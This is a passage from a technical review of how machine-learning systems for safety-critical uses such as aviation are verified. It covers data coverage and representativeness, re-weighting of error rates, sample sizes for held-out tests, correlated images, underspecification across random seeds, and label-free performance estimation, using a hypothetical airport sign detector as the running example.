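An actual dataset can produce a similar spread. A group at the German Aerospace Center analysed 1.97 million rows of simulated encounters for VerticalCAS, a neural network that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) divided each parameter's range into bins and measured coverage separately for each parameter. The data reached every bin for the time left before the aircraft are closest, about 90 percent of the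 bins for relative altitude, and 64 percent for the aircraft's own vertical speed. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) counted combinations of the same three parameters, apparently in the same data but with somewhat different ranges and bins. The data filled 6,455 of 192,000 combinations, or 3.4 percent.

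Some of those combinations cannot lead to a collision. With ten seconds left, an aircraft that can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute can close a vertical gap of about 530 feet. If the other aircraft is level and more than about 630 feet above or below, the two cannot come within the 100 feet that counts as a near collision. Stefani and colleagues removed these cases and those in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations, and the data filled 2,001 of them. Coverage fell to 2.6 percent because more than two-thirds of the combinations the data had filled were removed.

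Leaving aircraft that are moving apart out of the tests is hard to justify. A faulty network could issue a climb advisory that sends a descending pilot back toward the other aircraft, and a team that tested only converging and level flight would miss the fault.

### Rare conditions and re-weighting

A representative data set contains few examples of anything rare. If a sign half covered by snow appears in one image in 10,000, a random sample of 100,000 images will contain about ten. A detector that misses one such sign in ten would have about a one in three chance of finding all ten, so testers could easily overlook the problem. Collecting 1,000 examples by random sampling would take about ten million images. Photographing snowy signs deliberately makes more sense, but the data then no longer match the frequencies met in use, so the overall error rate by itself is a poor estimate of the error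 rate in use.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how test data with unrepresentative proportions can give a misleading accuracy. In its example, a system recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94 percent. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86 percent. Both measurements are correct, but at Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7 percent.

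The remedy is to measure the error rate in each group separately and combine the rates using the groups' real frequencies:

error in use = Σ w(g) · e(g)

Here w(g) is the share of cases in use that belong to group g, e(g) is the error rate measured on that group, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose a team tests the sign detector on equal numbers of clear and foggy images, although only 1 percent of the signs in use are in fog.

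| Condition | Share in use | Signs tested | Signs missed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Fog | 1% | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

The detector missed 210 of 2,000 signs, or 10.5 percent. Re-weighting the error rates of 1 percent without fog and 20 percent in fog gives an overall error of 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20% = 1.19%. Over-sampling fog gave a much better estimate of the error rate in fog, and re-weighting kept the over-sampling from distorting the total.

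Like the failure probability in Pai's formula, the result changes with the weights, so it holds only for one mix of conditions. It also depends on which examples are in each group. If the team photographed only thin fog, the 20 percent is too low, and changing the weights won't correct it. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing groups until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one, though he admits that hardly anyone could do this systematically. To set the weights, he estimates how often each condition occurs, describes how conditions depend on each other, and has a program calculate how often each combination occurs.

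Average accuracy can also hide complete failure on one group. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the certification company TÜV Austria and its research partners, gives the example of a system that inspects metal parts, of which 80 percent are blue and 20 percent red. On a random sample, the system could reach 80 percent accuracy by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. A certifier who cares about red parts has to set a separate minimum accuracy for them.

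Wiesbrock rejects combinatorial test sets for measuring quality because they include common and rare combinations about equally often. In an experiment with an object detector, *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) found that sets built to cover every pair, triple or quadruple of values did not reproduce the developer's quality figures, and concluded that such sets never will. One experiment cannot support that general conclusion, and re-weighting might reduce the difference. The objection is sound for raw scores, but combinatorial sets remain just as useful for finding failures.

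### Measuring the match

Checking representativeness means comparing the data with a target distribution. EASA's guidance mentions standard statistical tests for this, such as the chi-squared test, which checks whether the data could plausibly have come from the target. Stefani and colleagues found the test useless on a data set of nearly two million rows. It rejected every parameter, even one that matched its target almost perfectly, because at that size even a trivial difference is statistically significant.

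They turned to measures of how large the difference is. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where P(x) is the intended share of bin x and Q(x) is its share in the data. D is zero when the two match and grows when the data have too little of something the target contains. The other measure, Cramér's V, is the chi-squared result adjusted for the number of rows. Neither has an official pass mark, so the group proposed its own scales. These can disagree. A data set with 5 percent night images where the developer intended 20 percent has a divergence of about 0.14 (using natural logarithms), which the first scale calls good, and a Cramér's V of about 0.38, which the second calls poor. The group requires a data set to do well on both.

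The altitude data covered about 90 percent of the bins but failed on divergence, because most of the rows were within 500 feet of the other aircraft's altitude. The researchers had used expert judgement to choose the target, a broad bell curve. They note that real encounters also cluster at small differences in altitude, so the data may have been closer to reality than the target was. Even a good score would have shown only that the data matched the chosen target, so a certifier has to ask where the target came from.

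### What the MLEAP project found

The European Union funded a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways of meeting EASA's requirements. Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out and published their results in *Machine Learning Application Approval* (MLEAP Consortium, 2024). One of the project's three tasks was to find out how an applicant could show that data are complete and representative.

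The consortium worked on three uses of machine learning. A speech system transcribed air traffic controllers' instructions, and the target was to get at most 10 percent of words wrong across accents, noise and speaking speeds. A vision system looked for dents and lightning damage on aircraft, with a target of 95 percent accuracy. The third system was a neural network that reproduced the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The team identified more than 15 factors that affect the completeness and representativeness of data, and reviewed over 80 references. They tried the most promising methods on small practice data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on the three uses.

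No method could isolate the effect of even a few of the factors. Most had been designed for other purposes and gave only indirect information about completeness or representativeness, which experts had to interpret. Some were useful for tables of numbers and for images, but the experiments on speech, which used numerical summaries of the recordings, gave no helpful results. The consortium recommended planning the data from the description of the operating domain and using the trained model's behaviour to find what the plan had missed.

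EASA said the findings would support its rulemaking and its work on the industry standard. But EASA asks applicants to demonstrate two properties that its own research project found no tool could measure directly. For a network with a few numerical inputs, such as ACAS Xu, engineers can at least list the conditions and count. For images and speech, approval will depend heavily on experts' judgement, and applicants should say so instead of presenting a single percentage.

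### What auditors find

Schweighofer and colleagues list typical mistakes from TÜV Austria's audits of AI systems but don't report how often each occurred. Many are forms of data leakage, in which the model benefits during development or testing from information it would not have in use. Some developers put frames from one video into both the training and test sets, or leave duplicate records in both. Others use statistics from the whole data set to adjust or select the model's inputs before splitting the data, so the test data influence the model.

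The white paper's best-known example is a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. The researchers first split the data set of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients at random by image. Many patients therefore had X-rays on both sides of the split, and the model could do well by memorizing features of the patients. When the researchers later kept each patient's images on one side, performance fell. The sign detector's data would also need to be split so that all images of a given sign, and preferably all images of a given airport, are on one side.

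The auditors also found poorly defined domains. One system, for example, was trained and tested on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland but meant for use throughout Europe. Some definitions left out technical details of how the data were recorded. The white paper calls for written sampling instructions of the kind Nessler and colleagues proposed. Because people will interpret such instructions slightly differently, it uses the legal idea of an average informed user to decide what they cover. A statistical guarantee then depends partly on a legal-style judgement about wording, which is probably unavoidable for photographs.

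Other findings concerned neglected bias. Some data sets under-represented certain groups, and some developers noticed systematic weaknesses in unusual cases but ignored them because the overall score was good enough. Some systems also had no controls for drift, which includes shifts in the data distribution after deployment and changes in which answers are correct.

### From good data to good behaviour

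Even an excellent data set is evidence about the network only if several further assumptions hold. One is that the engineers listed the right parameters. If they left out reflections from wet paint, a data set can have complete coverage and contain no such reflections. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes a partial check from research on automated driving. Engineers measure how much of the recorded data fits the categories on their list, as well as how much of the domain the data cover. Recordings that fit no category point to something missing from the list, but the check can't detect anything that never happened during recording.

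Labels may also be consistently wrong. Suppose the labelling instructions say to ignore signs that are more than half hidden. A network that learns to ignore them could score perfectly on a test set labelled under the same instructions, yet miss a half-hidden "No entry" sign while the aircraft is taxiing. Automatic labels carry a similar risk. Cappi and colleagues calculated the positions of the runway corners in their synthetic images, which is more precise than marking them by hand. But if the airport database had a runway in the wrong place, every image of that runway would have the same error. Having outsiders relabel a sample from the original requirement could expose such mistakes, whereas more data from the same source would repeat them.

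Coverage is weaker evidence when the images are synthetic, because a developer can quickly generate images for every combination of fog and distance, whether or not the fog looks real. Cappi and colleagues left it to future work to show that their synthetic images represent what a real camera would record. TÜV Austria's auditors met developers who had applied filters to ordinary images instead of collecting images in difficult conditions, so their systems had been neither trained nor tested on real examples of those conditions. Misses on synthetic images are still useful, because engineers can look for the same failures in real images. Successes are weaker evidence until somebody has compared the detector's errors on matched real and synthetic images.

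Finally, the network may ignore the features that the data cover well. In a well-known example, a classifier that seemed to tell huskies from wolves had learned to detect snow. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, trace this to a lack of huskies photographed in snow. Pairwise coverage would have exposed the gap if someone had listed the background as a parameter. Cappi and colleagues suggest sorting the features of an image by whether the network should depend on them. Runway markings are essential, tyre marks may help but should not be necessary, and the colour of the surrounding fields should not matter. If analysis shows that the network relies on the colour of the fields, the engineers should change the data or retrain the network.

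### Does higher coverage mean fewer failures?

Stefani and colleagues call coverage "necessary but not sufficient" for safety, since filling a bin shows only that someone tried that condition. Experiments on how well coverage predicts performance have had mixed results.

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, compared images of aircraft on the ground in northern and southern California. As Lanus, Lee and Freeman summarise the results, the northern images covered 93 percent of the listed combinations and the southern ones 83 percent. Performance fell when a model trained in the south was tested in the north, but not the other way round. Coverage predicted the direction of the drop, but with only two regions there was an even chance of this happening by luck. Their later experiments with RarePlanes, a collection of aircraft images, are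 more informative because the researchers deliberately withheld particular conditions from training. Coverage had a clear statistical effect for image resolution, type of landscape and hour of day, but none for camera angle, and the results for season depended on how they measured performance.

In 2025, Lanus and colleagues used simpler models to study how the frequency of each combination affects performance. Uneven frequencies sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and the usual ways of ranking a model's inputs by importance did not predict which would happen. Adding data did not always help.

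*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) gives the most favourable result. Across many methods of choosing a small training set from a larger one, sets that covered more of the classes produced more accurate models. This is partly expected, since a model cannot learn to recognise a class it has never been shown. *VoxelSBFL* (2026) made a stricter comparison, using a tool that predicts when robots controlled by AI models will fail. As the researchers added recorded robot movements, both coverage and the tool's accuracy rose, but once they controlled for the amount of data, they found no evidence that coverage explained the improvement. The result may not carry over to the robots' own models, since the tool only predicts failures, but few studies of coverage control for the amount of data.

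These results support using coverage mainly to find gaps. If the sign detector's data contain no worn signs in snow, the developer has a specific reason to expect failures on such signs and can collect images of them or exclude snow from the approved domain. A rise in coverage from 90 to 95 percent gives much less reason to expect fewer failures, especially if the data set also doubled in size.

*M$^3$-Test* (2026) tests models that answer questions about pictures, and it judges a set of tests by the failures the set exposes. The researchers first ran a complete library of altered pictures and questions, then checked how many of the known failures a smaller, combinatorial selection would have found. A developer could do the same for the sign detector by running every available image once and checking which failures a 40-image pairwise set would have caught.

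## Performance statistics on held-out tests

After collecting test images, a team must compute a performance statistic from the network's answers and use it to support a claim about safety. Either step can go wrong even when the data are good.

A score on a held-out test set estimates the generalisation error, which is the average error over the distribution that the test inputs came from. If a network gets 100 of 1,000 test images wrong, its measured error rate is 10 percent. Another random sample of 1,000 images would probably give a slightly different rate. Pai shows that if every wrong answer counts as 1 and every right answer as 0, the generalisation error equals the failure probability given earlier, Σ e(x) · P(x).

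### Accuracy and missed signs

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Suppose the camera records 10,000 images while aircraft taxi, and 100 of them contain a "No entry" sign. A network that always answers "no sign" is right 9,900 times, so its accuracy is 99 percent. A working detector might find 95 of the 100 signs and also report signs in 200 images that have none. Its accuracy is just under 98 percent, lower than that of the network that always answers "no sign".

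The false negative rate is the share of images containing a sign in which the network misses it. Recall is the share in which the network finds it, so the two add up to 100 percent. The working detector has a false negative rate of 5 percent and a recall of 95 percent, while the network that always outputs "no sign" has a recall of zero.

Pai sets requirements for the false negative rate, because a missed sign can leave a distracted crew without a warning. False alarms also matter, because pilots who hear many of them may start to ignore alerts, and about two-thirds of the working detector's reports are false. Pai leaves false alarms to later work and concedes that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic.

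### From a safety target to a miss rate per image

Pai starts from the target for a minor failure, one in a thousand per flight hour. A fault tree divides this among the parts of the system and allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Pai halves that figure, assuming an aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight. The sign detector may therefore fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, or one in 5,000.

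The counting rule uses 12 images per approach, a number that depends on how long the system has to react. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, about 15 metres per second, and the camera must detect the sign from no more than 85 metres away. The aircraft travels 46 metres in the three seconds the pilot needs to respond, and another 20 metres while braking. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the network to detect the sign.

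The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so it fails when the network misses 7 or more. Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in a single image, and assume for now that misses are independent. The binomial formula then gives

P(no alert) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ,

with the sum running from i = 7 to i = 12. C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images the network misses. For p = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The other five terms add very little, and the total is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, one missed sign in 20,000.

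That is four times better than the target. The system can tolerate a miss rate of up to about 0.124, the value of p at which the sum reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai requires a rate of at most 0.1 in testing, to leave a margin. A fairly mediocre network would pass, because the counting rule requires only 6 detections in 12 chances. Requiring fewer detections would allow an even worse network, but false detections could then trigger an alert more easily.

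### How many images the test needs

A measured miss rate of 0.1 is reassuring only if the true rate is unlikely to exceed 0.124. To find out how large the test must be, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over independent samples is likely to stray from the true average:

P(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2ηε²)

Here η is the number of samples and ε is the tolerance, the largest error in the estimate that the team will accept. Calling the right-hand side δ and solving for η gives

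η ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

The gap between 0.124 and 0.1 is 0.024. Pai halves it as a safety margin, so ε = 0.012, and sets δ = 0.001. The number of samples is then ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), or about 7.601 / 0.000288, which rounds up to 26,393.

Pai chose δ to be of roughly the same order as the safety target, but the target concerns how often the system misses a sign, while δ is how often a test of this size would, by bad luck in the choice of images, give an estimate that is off by more than 0.012. A certifier could reasonably want a much smaller δ for a catastrophic failure. This would require relatively few extra images, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Greater precision requires many more, since halving ε quadruples the number of images.

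Hoeffding's inequality also requires a larger test than necessary here, because it holds for any error rate, including 50 percent, where results vary most from sample to sample. As Pai notes, other methods allow smaller tests if their assumptions hold. With the usual normal approximation and a miss rate near 0.1, about 6,800 independent images would give the same tolerance at the same δ.

Many tests are much smaller than that, so the range around the score matters as much as the score. A 95 percent confidence interval is calculated so that, if the test were repeated many times, 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true value. If a network misses 20 of 200 signs, the Clopper–Pearson method, which is designed for proportions, gives an interval of about 6 to 15 percent. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.4 to 19.6 percent. By either calculation, the true miss rate could be above Pai's limit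 of 12.4 percent.

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, compared methods for calculating confidence intervals on 24 medical tasks, with 19 trained models for each. The number of cases needed for a reliable interval ranged from a few dozen to several thousand, depending on the performance measure and how the researchers averaged it. They also warn about intervals that shrink to a single point. The bootstrap, a popular method, draws new samples from the test results. If a network finds all 50 signs in a small test, every new sample also contains no misses, and the bootstrap gives an interval from 0 to 0 for the miss rate. Clopper–Pearson gives an upper limit of about 7 percent for the same result. According to André and colleagues, the FDA requires companies to report confidence intervals when they submit AI-enabled medical devices, but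 a certifier also needs to know which method produced the interval.

### The claim a good result supports

Suppose the team draws 26,393 images of signs independently, the labels are correct, nobody has used the images before, and the network misses the sign in 2,639 of them, or 10 percent. The test then supports the claim that the tested version of the network misses the sign in at most 11.2 percent of single images drawn at random from the same distribution as the test images. The procedure used to reach this claim has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a false claim.

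This is a strong claim by the standards of software evidence because it includes a number and a stated risk of error. But it applies to single images, and the crew's alerts are based on sequences of images.

### Twelve images of the same sign

The binomial calculation assumes that a miss in one image doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. But the camera takes all 12 images in just over a second, so they show the same sign in the same light through the same lens.

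Suppose that in one approach per thousand, something covers enough of the sign that the network misses it in all 12 images. The system then fails in at least one approach per 1,000, which is at least five times the target rate of one in 5,000, yet the per-image miss rate rises only from 10 percent to about 10.1 percent. Even if the network never missed a sign in any other approach, the system would still fail five times as often as the target allows, while the network's overall miss rate would be 0.1 percent, a hundredth of the 10 percent that Pai allows.

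Signs that are still readable can also cause too many failures. If one sign in 100 is so faded that the network misses it in half the images, the network will miss such a sign seven or more times in 39 percent of approaches to it. Those signs alone would cause about 39 failures in 10,000 approaches, against a target of two.

Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but argues that the requirements remain valid because the independence assumption serves only to set them. The team must still verify the requirements on realistic, correlated data. Pai also argues that random misses lie between the best case, in which the network is always right, and the worst, in which it consistently misses the sign. On this view, a system that meets requirements derived from random misses will meet the safety target.

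The covered sign is a counterexample to that last step if the team checks only the per-image miss rate. But Pai's list also includes the original requirement, that the system fail to detect a sign in fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, and Pai wants that verified on correlated data as well. That requires running complete approaches through the network and the counting rule, then counting missed alerts. To support the target with 95 percent confidence, a team would need about 15,000 independent approaches with no missed alerts. Meeting the per-image rate is weak evidence that the crew will get their alerts, though the rate is still a useful design goal and an easy way to reject bad networks early.

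Correlation also makes the test set smaller than it looks. Hoeffding's inequality needs 26,393 independent samples, and a team that films 2,200 approaches and keeps 12 images from each has the right number of images but far less information. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a standard approximation for the number of independent samples that such data are worth:

effective sample size ≈ N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

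N is the number of images, m is the average number per approach, and ρ is the correlation between results within an approach. The guide's example uses 600 segments of brain recordings, 20 from each person. With a correlation of 0.6, they are equivalent to about 48 independent segments. With the same correlation and 12 images per approach, the sign detector's 26,393 images are equivalent to about 3,500 independent images. The team would need about 200,000 images, from nearly 17,000 approaches, to meet the requirement in Pai's calculation.

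*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the same divisor also widens the confidence interval, in proportion to the divisor's square root. The divisor is 7.6 here, so an interval that accounts for the dependence between images is about 2.8 times as wide as one that treats them as independent.

A data set's effective size depends on what is being estimated. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) reports an experiment on documents in which the same 1,000 rows were worth about 217 independent observations for estimating a median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. A developer who reports an effective sample size should therefore calculate it for the miss rate.

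Because ρ is rarely known precisely, *Model validation in machine learning* recommends relying mainly on the number of independent units. The unit depends on the claim. Each approach counts as one unit if the claim is about new approaches to signs the team has already filmed, but each sign counts as one if the claim is about signs new to the network. If a manufacturer wanted to claim that the detector works at airports in general, a million images from three airports could provide as little information as three observations.

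### Using one test set many times

The calculation of the sample size also assumes that the team fixed the network before seeing any test results. When a team tests 20 versions and submits the best, the winner's score is partly luck, as the section on process evidence explained. If the team decides on all 20 versions in advance, it can correct for this cheaply. The chance that at least one of k results is misleading is at most k times the chance for a single result, so the formula becomes

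η ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²).

For 20 versions, the test needs 36,794 independent images instead of 26,393.

The correction requires more test images if engineers see each score before they design the next version. Suppose they test 100 new versions and learn only whether each one beat the previous one. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of results, and each could lead to a different final network. The same formula then gives about 267,000 images. This is a worst case, and most teams would fit their work to the test set much less efficiently. But a certifier cannot easily tell how much a team has done this, so it is simpler to test the final network once on images the developers have never seen.

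*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) tried to repair image classifiers that relied on irrelevant features, and chose settings by their performance on validation data. That performance considerably overestimated the results on the test data, and for the harder data sets it sometimes led to the wrong choice. One reason was that in all but one of the data sets, each rare group had only two validation images. A network that gets such images right half the time has a one-in-four chance of getting both right. With 20 such versions to choose from, at least one would almost certainly do so by chance.

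Luck in training sometimes carries over from one test to another, but the only way to find out is to run the second test. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. It scored each network by how many of its answers provably stay the same when the image changes slightly. For handwritten digits, scores on two test sets had correlations of at least 96.6 percent. For images of frost on Mars, the correlation was weak, so the best network on one test set could be unremarkable on the other.

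### Averages and the groups inside them

A certifier can ask for a separate miss rate in fog, but measuring it requires enough foggy images. If 1 percent of the 26,393 test images are foggy, there are about 264 of them. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a tolerance of 12 percentage points, ten times as wide as for the whole set. A measured miss rate of 10 percent in fog would be compatible with a true rate of 22 percent.

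Testers also have to think of a condition, such as fog, before they can test a model on it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for groups of images that nobody had named in advance and on which models perform poorly. They trained 1,800 models to judge whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, using images from four collections, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Models that did better on the familiar collections generally did better on the new one too (correlation 0.86). Researchers have often taken this pattern as a sign that models rarely rely on misleading features.

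Salaudeen and colleagues then had a program search the new images for a subset in which the pattern reversed. It found one with 55,000 images, over 70 percent of the collection, in which models with better scores on familiar data tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.60). The patients affected included those with disease of the lining around the lungs. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75 percent of patients at another.

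The researchers used a program to search for subsets where the positive correlation reversed, so finding one is less surprising. To guard against chance, they checked the subset on models not used in the search, and they found that random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation. Their results also varied widely. In a collection of photographs and drawings of objects, the largest subset with a clear reversal contained only 6 percent of the images. Still, a hospital that buys a model only because it has the best average score may be choosing badly for most of its patients.

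### Equal scores, different networks

Two networks can get the same score on a held-out test and behave differently in use, even if they were trained on the same data by the same method. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data.

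"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" illustrates underspecification with a simple model of an epidemic. In the early stages, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β measures how quickly the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. In an invented example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day, so early data cannot distinguish between them, however much is collected. Yet about 30 percent of the population is ill at the peak in the first case, and less than 5 percent in the second.

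The researchers looked for the same effect in neural networks by retraining several systems many times, changing little except the random seed. They confirmed that the copies did about equally well on an ordinary held-out test. Then they gave the copies stress tests, which probe behaviour the ordinary test leaves out.

| Retrained networks | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 image classifiers (ResNet-50) | 75.9% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated images: 19.7% accuracy, standard deviation 2.4 points |
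| 30 larger image classifiers (BiT) | 86.2% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 points | Changed contrast: 46.2% accuracy, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| 100 language models that work out what a pronoun refers to (BERT) | 96.0 to 96.5% accuracy | Correlation between the model's gender associations and the share of women in each job: 0.26 to 0.51 |

Scores on the ordinary test did little to predict which copies would do well under stress. For the image classifiers, the correlation between accuracy on the ordinary test and accuracy on the altered images was weak and could have been zero.

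The medical results were less clear. Ten copies of a system that detects eye disease varied more in performance on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test, and sampling noise was an unlikely explanation. Ten copies of a system that classifies skin conditions also varied in how well they did on different skin types, but for most types the variation could have been noise. D'Amour and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory.

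They distinguish underspecification from the more familiar problem of a misleading cue in the data. If surgeons draw ink marks around suspicious moles, a network trained on the photographs will do best by using the ink, and every copy should have the same defect. An underspecified procedure may produce a sound network or a defective one, and the team can't use the ordinary test to choose between them. The choice doesn't affect the overall error rate if the images met in use follow the test distribution, because all the copies then make about equally many errors. It matters when the distribution shifts, or for groups that make up a small part of it.

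Later work has found the effect in newer systems. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, trained a speech recogniser six times with different seeds. On held-out recordings from the same source as the training data, the share of words the versions got wrong differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' speech, the share differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version that did best on the held-out recordings did worst.

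For Black speakers, the group for which the recogniser performed worst, the six versions differed by 4.68 points, while the confidence interval for any one version was only 1.76 points wide. Such an interval accounts for the choice of test recordings but not for chance differences between training runs, and a bigger test does not change that. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged another test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the interval for their measure of unfairness became nine times narrower, but the spread between random seeds hardly changed. More varied training data reduced the spread on most measures but did not eliminate it. The study covers one family of models, and six runs give only a rough idea of the spread.

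Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated how variation between seeds affects comparisons of medical systems. When they assumed that accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a claim that one method beat another by one point was likely to be false, however large the test. They took their estimates of this variation from small studies, so they may have overestimated the problem for large ones.

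*PolyPythias* (2025), by contrast, examined fifty training runs of language models of several sizes and found that accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, apart from a few outliers whose training had visibly gone wrong. Scores for social bias varied much more, but the study tentatively attributes this more to small, unreliable tests than to real differences between the models.

A certifier approves one fixed network, so variation in scores across random seeds does not invalidate that network's score. But if the manufacturer retrains the sign detector, even with the same data and settings, an unchanged score on the ordinary test does not justify skipping the tests on worn signs and in fog.

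### Estimating errors without labels

When a detector is installed at a new airport, its camera collects thousands of unlabelled images a day. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the detector's error rate without labels.

One method, importance weighting, applies the re-weighting used earlier for fog, with weights estimated from the new images. Another uses the network's confidence. The team chooses a confidence level so that the share of old test images above it equals the network's accuracy on those images. The share of new images above the same level is then the estimate of the network's accuracy on the new images.

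In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted data sets. They called a method effective on a data set if the rank correlation between its ordering of the models and the correct ordering was above 0.7. Nine of the ten methods were effective on two standard sets of artificially blurred and distorted pictures, but none were effective on two sets of wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations. On chest X-rays of a group that models handle badly, only one method was effective, and four ranked the models nearly backwards.

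Yu and colleagues suspect overconfidence is the cause. A network that has learned to associate blond hair with women will misclassify a blond man's hair with high confidence, so a method that relies on confidence counts the error as a correct prediction. Even a perfect ranking would be of limited use to a certifier, because the best network may still not be good enough.

No amount of unlabelled data can solve the problem without further assumptions. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that unlabelled inputs show how common each kind of input has become, but not which answers are now correct. If an airport introduced a sign that looked almost the same as an old one but had a different meaning, the images would barely change, yet many of the old answers would be wrong. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*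 (2026) notes that estimation methods commonly assume that the same input still has the same correct answer. That assumption is reasonable for road or airport signs, which rarely change, but riskier for medical records, because diagnostic practice changes.

Recent methods for estimating error rates without labels are still too imprecise for a safety requirement. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that most estimates from its better method were within 0.1 of the true error rate, but Pai's calculation requires a tolerance of 0.012. One person could label 185 randomly chosen images of signs in an afternoon. By Hoeffding's inequality, those labels, if correct, would also give a tolerance of 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, however the distribution had shifted.

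Unlabelled data are more useful when combined with a few labels. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) develops estimates of recall and the false positive rate that use a small labelled sample and a large unlabelled one. In methods of this kind, a model predicts the missing labels, and the labelled sample is used to correct the estimate for errors in those predictions. Better predictions reduce the number of labels needed for an equally precise estimate, but someone still has to label a random sample of images from the new airport.

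## Robustness tests and mathematical proofs

A labelled sample from the new airport would show how often the detector misses signs there, but not how easily its output changes in fog or when part of the camera fails. Engineers call a network robust if its behaviour changes little under such conditions, but they define the term in several ways.

Agogino and colleagues compare definitions of robustness. For conventional software, it is the extent to which a program keeps operating correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions. Of the machine-learning documents they cite, one requires that small variations in the input produce only small variations in the output, and another requires a system to maintain its performance under all foreseeable operating conditions. Their own NASA definition requires a model to keep its intended behaviour when its input changes by a bounded amount. A network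 that outputs "no sign" for every image meets the requirement about small variations because its output never changes, but it fails the NASA definition because it never behaved as intended.

Most research uses a narrower, local definition that a computer can check. A network f is robust at an image x, for a distance ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Here d measures how far apart two images are, often by the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, ε = 1/255 lets each value rise by one step, fall by one step or stay the same. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so there are up to 3³⁰⁷² versions of it (more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵), which is too many to test.

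The local definition doesn't require f(x) to be correct, so engineers normally apply it to images the network already gets right. The definition also cannot hold at decision boundaries, where the answer is supposed to change, so Agogino and colleagues exempt them.

### Fog, dirt and failed sensors

The simplest robustness test alters ordinary test images and measures the error rate again. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich turned this into a standard benchmark in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They altered a well-known collection of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and fog, each at five strengths. D'Amour and colleagues took the pixelated and low-contrast images for their stress tests from this benchmark.

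A simple simulation of fog mixes each pixel with a uniform grey:

seen = t · true + (1 − t) · fog, where t = e^(−βd)

In this formula, d is the distance to the object and β is the thickness of the fog. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which t falls to 5 percent. With a visibility of 100 metres, a sign 16 metres away keeps about 62 percent of its contrast, while a sign at 85 metres, the greatest distance in Pai's example, keeps about 8 percent. A test that adds the same grey to every image therefore adds too much fog to near signs or too little to distant ones.

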